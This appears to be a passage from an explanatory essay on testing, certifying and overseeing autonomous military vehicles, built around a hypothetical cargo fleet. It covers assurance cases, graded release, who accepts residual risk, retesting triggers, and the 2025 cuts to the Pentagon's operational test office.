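Testers deliberately provoke behaviour that could injure them. Before any test that may endanger people, the program manager must give the testers the relevant safety documents, including the record of accepted risks. A readiness review then covers safety certifications, hazards and contingency plans.

For the hypothetical fleet, the team could test first in an empty yard, then with a dummy, then with a volunteer who has room to step clear, and finally during ordinary loading. If a vehicle exceeded its 5-centimetre limit, a chain that goes tight after 20 centimetres would stop it before it reached the wall, without anyone having to react.

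Software can sometimes replace the chain. Porter and colleagues describe safety middleware that the US Air Force was developing, which takes control from an aircraft's less tested software when the aircraft enters forbidden conditions, such as leaving a permitted area. Early prototypes may lack such middleware, in which case a human operator can intervene instead, but only in tasks that a person can meaningfully oversee. Testers should record every intervention as a breach, because otherwise the test record will understate how often the vehicle breaks its limits.

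Dummies cause a different problem, because a good detector may correctly register that a dummy is not a person. If the detector passes readable labels to the planner, testers can change the label from "mannequin" to "person" and see how the planner responds. This tests the planner but not the detector, so some stopping tests need real people in safe positions.

The dispatch agent also needs the equivalent of a chain. That would be a closed network and somebody watching the agent live, which AISI did not have for its July exercise.

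### Assurance cases

An assurance case, such as the safety case that UL 4600 requires, connects the evidence to the decision by breaking one large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the invented fleet, the large claim might be that loading accidents caused by the vehicles' software injure no more than one person in ten years. It could rest on these smaller claims:

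- The software starts to break the loading rule at no more than 1% of stops (300 random stops).
- The monitor stops at least 99% of those breaches (300 demands).
- The software and the monitor do not fail for the same reason (analysis of the design).
- No more than one breach in 50 injures anyone (films of loaders and force measurements on a dummy).

Multiplying 50,000 stops by 1%, 1% and one in 50 gives 0.1 injuries a year. The layout also shows that no trial supports the claim that failures are independent. If one breach in ten were impossible for the monitor to stop, the estimate would rise to about 1.1 injuries a year.

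The main weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually know what conclusion their employer wants. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated much of the work as paperwork. An independent reviewer whose only job is to look for false claims offers some protection, as long as the program must answer the reviewer's objections.

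### Certifying tasks and releasing a system in stages

With task-based certification, the base can approve a system for one task at a time, much as an army licenses a soldier to drive one type of truck before another. It might permit the invented vehicles to drive between yards and to load in daylight, but not to load at night.

Tasks are harder to separate in software than on a licence. An update meant to improve night loading may change how the vehicle behaves by day, so each update can require repeating the tests behind every certificate. Failures can also occur when the vehicle switches between tasks. For example, a vehicle that loads and drives safely might stop loading and start driving as a soldier returns with one more crate.

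Graded release adds a way to collect evidence for a system's next task while it performs its present one. Porter and colleagues compare this approach to the supervised training of medical residents. In their military example, a multi-role aircraft receives approval for reconnaissance only. On those missions, it records when it would have carried out an electronic attack. If evaluators judge the recorded decisions good enough, the aircraft may carry out electronic attacks, at first with human approval each time. Graded release requires the later functions to exist already and lack only approval, unlike a program that adds functions as engineers finish them.

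The hypothetical fleet could start by making real deliveries with a mechanical lock on the wheels at every dock. The loader would release the lock, and the software would record when it would have driven off. Three months of service would provide 12,500 recorded decisions. If none broke the loading rule, the upper limit on decisions that break it would be about 12 a year, far lower than the limit from the 1,000 test stops without the monitor.

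This method has weaknesses that are easy to overlook when comparing the vehicles to residents. A software update can change all 20 vehicles overnight, while a resident's judgement doesn't change that suddenly. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that changes may require retesting functions that evaluators have already approved. Supervisors also lose concentration, as the operator in Tempe did. Recorded decisions don't show how people would react if the software were driving. The recording system also needs protection, because an adversary might learn the vehicle's weaknesses by reading the data, or corrupt its training or evaluation by altering the data.

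The base should therefore set the conditions for each promotion before the first stage starts. Otherwise it may declare the vehicles ready just because a scheduled date has arrived.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Testers supply evidence but do not accept the residual risk. Under the military's system safety rules, a program manager may accept Medium and Low risks, a more senior program executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the head of acquisition for the armed service accepts High ones. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

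The way testers count accidents can therefore determine who decides whether to accept a risk. Before the invented fleet had a tested monitor, the risk of a lost finger was rated Medium per stop but High per vehicle per year. The program manager could accept a Medium risk alone, but a High one would go to the head of acquisition, and someone would have to consult the loaders' representative.

The Pentagon's operational test office doesn't accept the risk either. CBS News reports that a weapon needs the office's "signoff" before full production, but the instruction only requires a major program to wait until the office has submitted its report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The instruction does not require the report to be favourable.

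Whoever accepts the risk needs to know what the testers did not try. The Department of Defense requires test plans to list limitations and their likely effect on the evaluation, and test reports to cover both limitations and results. If testers lose required data, the test remains incomplete unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation waives the requirement.

A useful report identifies gaps in the testing and recommends what to do about them. The invented fleet's report might state that the testers made ten stops on ice with a dummy and none with a person, that the vehicle slid once, and that nobody should load in icy yards until further tests are done. It might also state that the dummies were all adult-sized, so no test represented a child in the yard. A summary table should use different colours for "no breaches seen" and "not tested".

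### Changes that reopen the decision

The instruction lists modifications, declining performance, and new surroundings, missions or threats as reasons to test a fielded system again. The program manager must also set measurable triggers for retesting, which can include the passage of time. For AI systems, the Department of Defense's testing manual also requires programs to have a monitoring plan and test organisations to enable timely detection of "data drift", when the system's inputs gradually stop resembling the data developers used to build it.

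At the hypothetical base, drift could begin when the loaders change from orange vests to green ones. If the detector was trained on photographs of orange vests, the vehicles might miss more people even though nobody had changed the software. Drift could also follow an update to the planner, the arrival of a new type of vehicle at the docks, or a winter schedule that doubles the number of stops made in the dark.

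The team can calculate a trigger for breaches too. If the true rate were five a year, fewer than one month in 100 would have three or more. Three in a month would therefore be a good reason to halt the fleet and reopen the decision. The trigger works only if overhead cameras keep recording breaches in which nobody gets hurt.

The manual also requires test organisations to support automatic alerts, disengagement and a return to an earlier version of the software. Returning to an earlier version is usually faster than a repair, but it brings back any faults that the update fixed. The base should know which faults those are before it needs to return to the earlier version.

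### Fielding sooner or testing longer

People keep using the existing equipment while a new system is tested. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars could lead to many avoidable deaths. In most of the futures they modelled, introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for much safer ones.

The same argument could apply to the invented base. Suppose its ordinary trucks injure one loader a year, and the limit of 0.1 injuries a year for the new fleet is right. Spending three years on 150,000 test stops while the trucks kept working would lead to nearly three avoidable injuries. But if a tenth of the breaches are ones the monitor can't stop, the limit for the new fleet is about 1.1 injuries a year, which is no better than the trucks' rate. A month spent trying to make the software and the monitor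 fail together would therefore be more useful than three years of ordinary stops.

More testing doesn't always delay fielding. The instruction encourages realistic testing early in development, when redesign costs less. If testers had found the problem with crouching soldiers while the detector was still a prototype, the fleet's designers could have moved a camera. Finding it after the maker has built 20 vehicles could delay the whole program.

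The case for early fielding is strongest when any harm would be small and reversible and the base can halt the system quickly. The case is much weaker for a weapon that could start a war, because there would be no second attempt in which to use what was learned in service.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. His memo limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth wrote that a review had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he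 estimated savings of $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects a year later. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Other accounts start from 118 or 126 posts, so the size of the cut depends on the baseline. Accounts that stop at 30 also omit the partial recovery to 45.

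The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO reports that several factors contributed to the drop, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. By GAO's count of posts, the office had about three programs per civilian post before the cuts and nearly six just after them. If the office still oversees 173 programs, the recovery to 45 posts has lowered that ratio to about four.

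Much of the public detail comes from a letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published in August. The letter opposes the cuts but quotes GAO's findings with page numbers. Staff had to take on more programs, programs in fields where they lacked expertise, or both. The memo also ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the office's test data. For about two months, staff had trouble overseeing programs because they couldn't access the data. GAO warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it also credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes.

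GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. That absence is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, since faults that testers never documented are hard to count. The cuts would probably make little difference to the invented cargo fleet. The office mainly oversees expensive or critical programs, so the armed service's own test agency would plan the fleet's tests.

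The gap in oversight may be larger for programs on the faster "middle tier" acquisition route. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that oversight. The office's staff worried that the armed services might use such routes to avoid operational testing.

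Judging the effects has also become harder for outsiders. The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026) describes how the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view on 30 July 2026. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of US weaknesses. That danger is plausible, but the public and independent engineers could learn from the same reports which weapons had failed their tests. In her letter, Warren argues that the law requires an unclassified version without distribution controls, and she asks the Pentagon to restore the reports.
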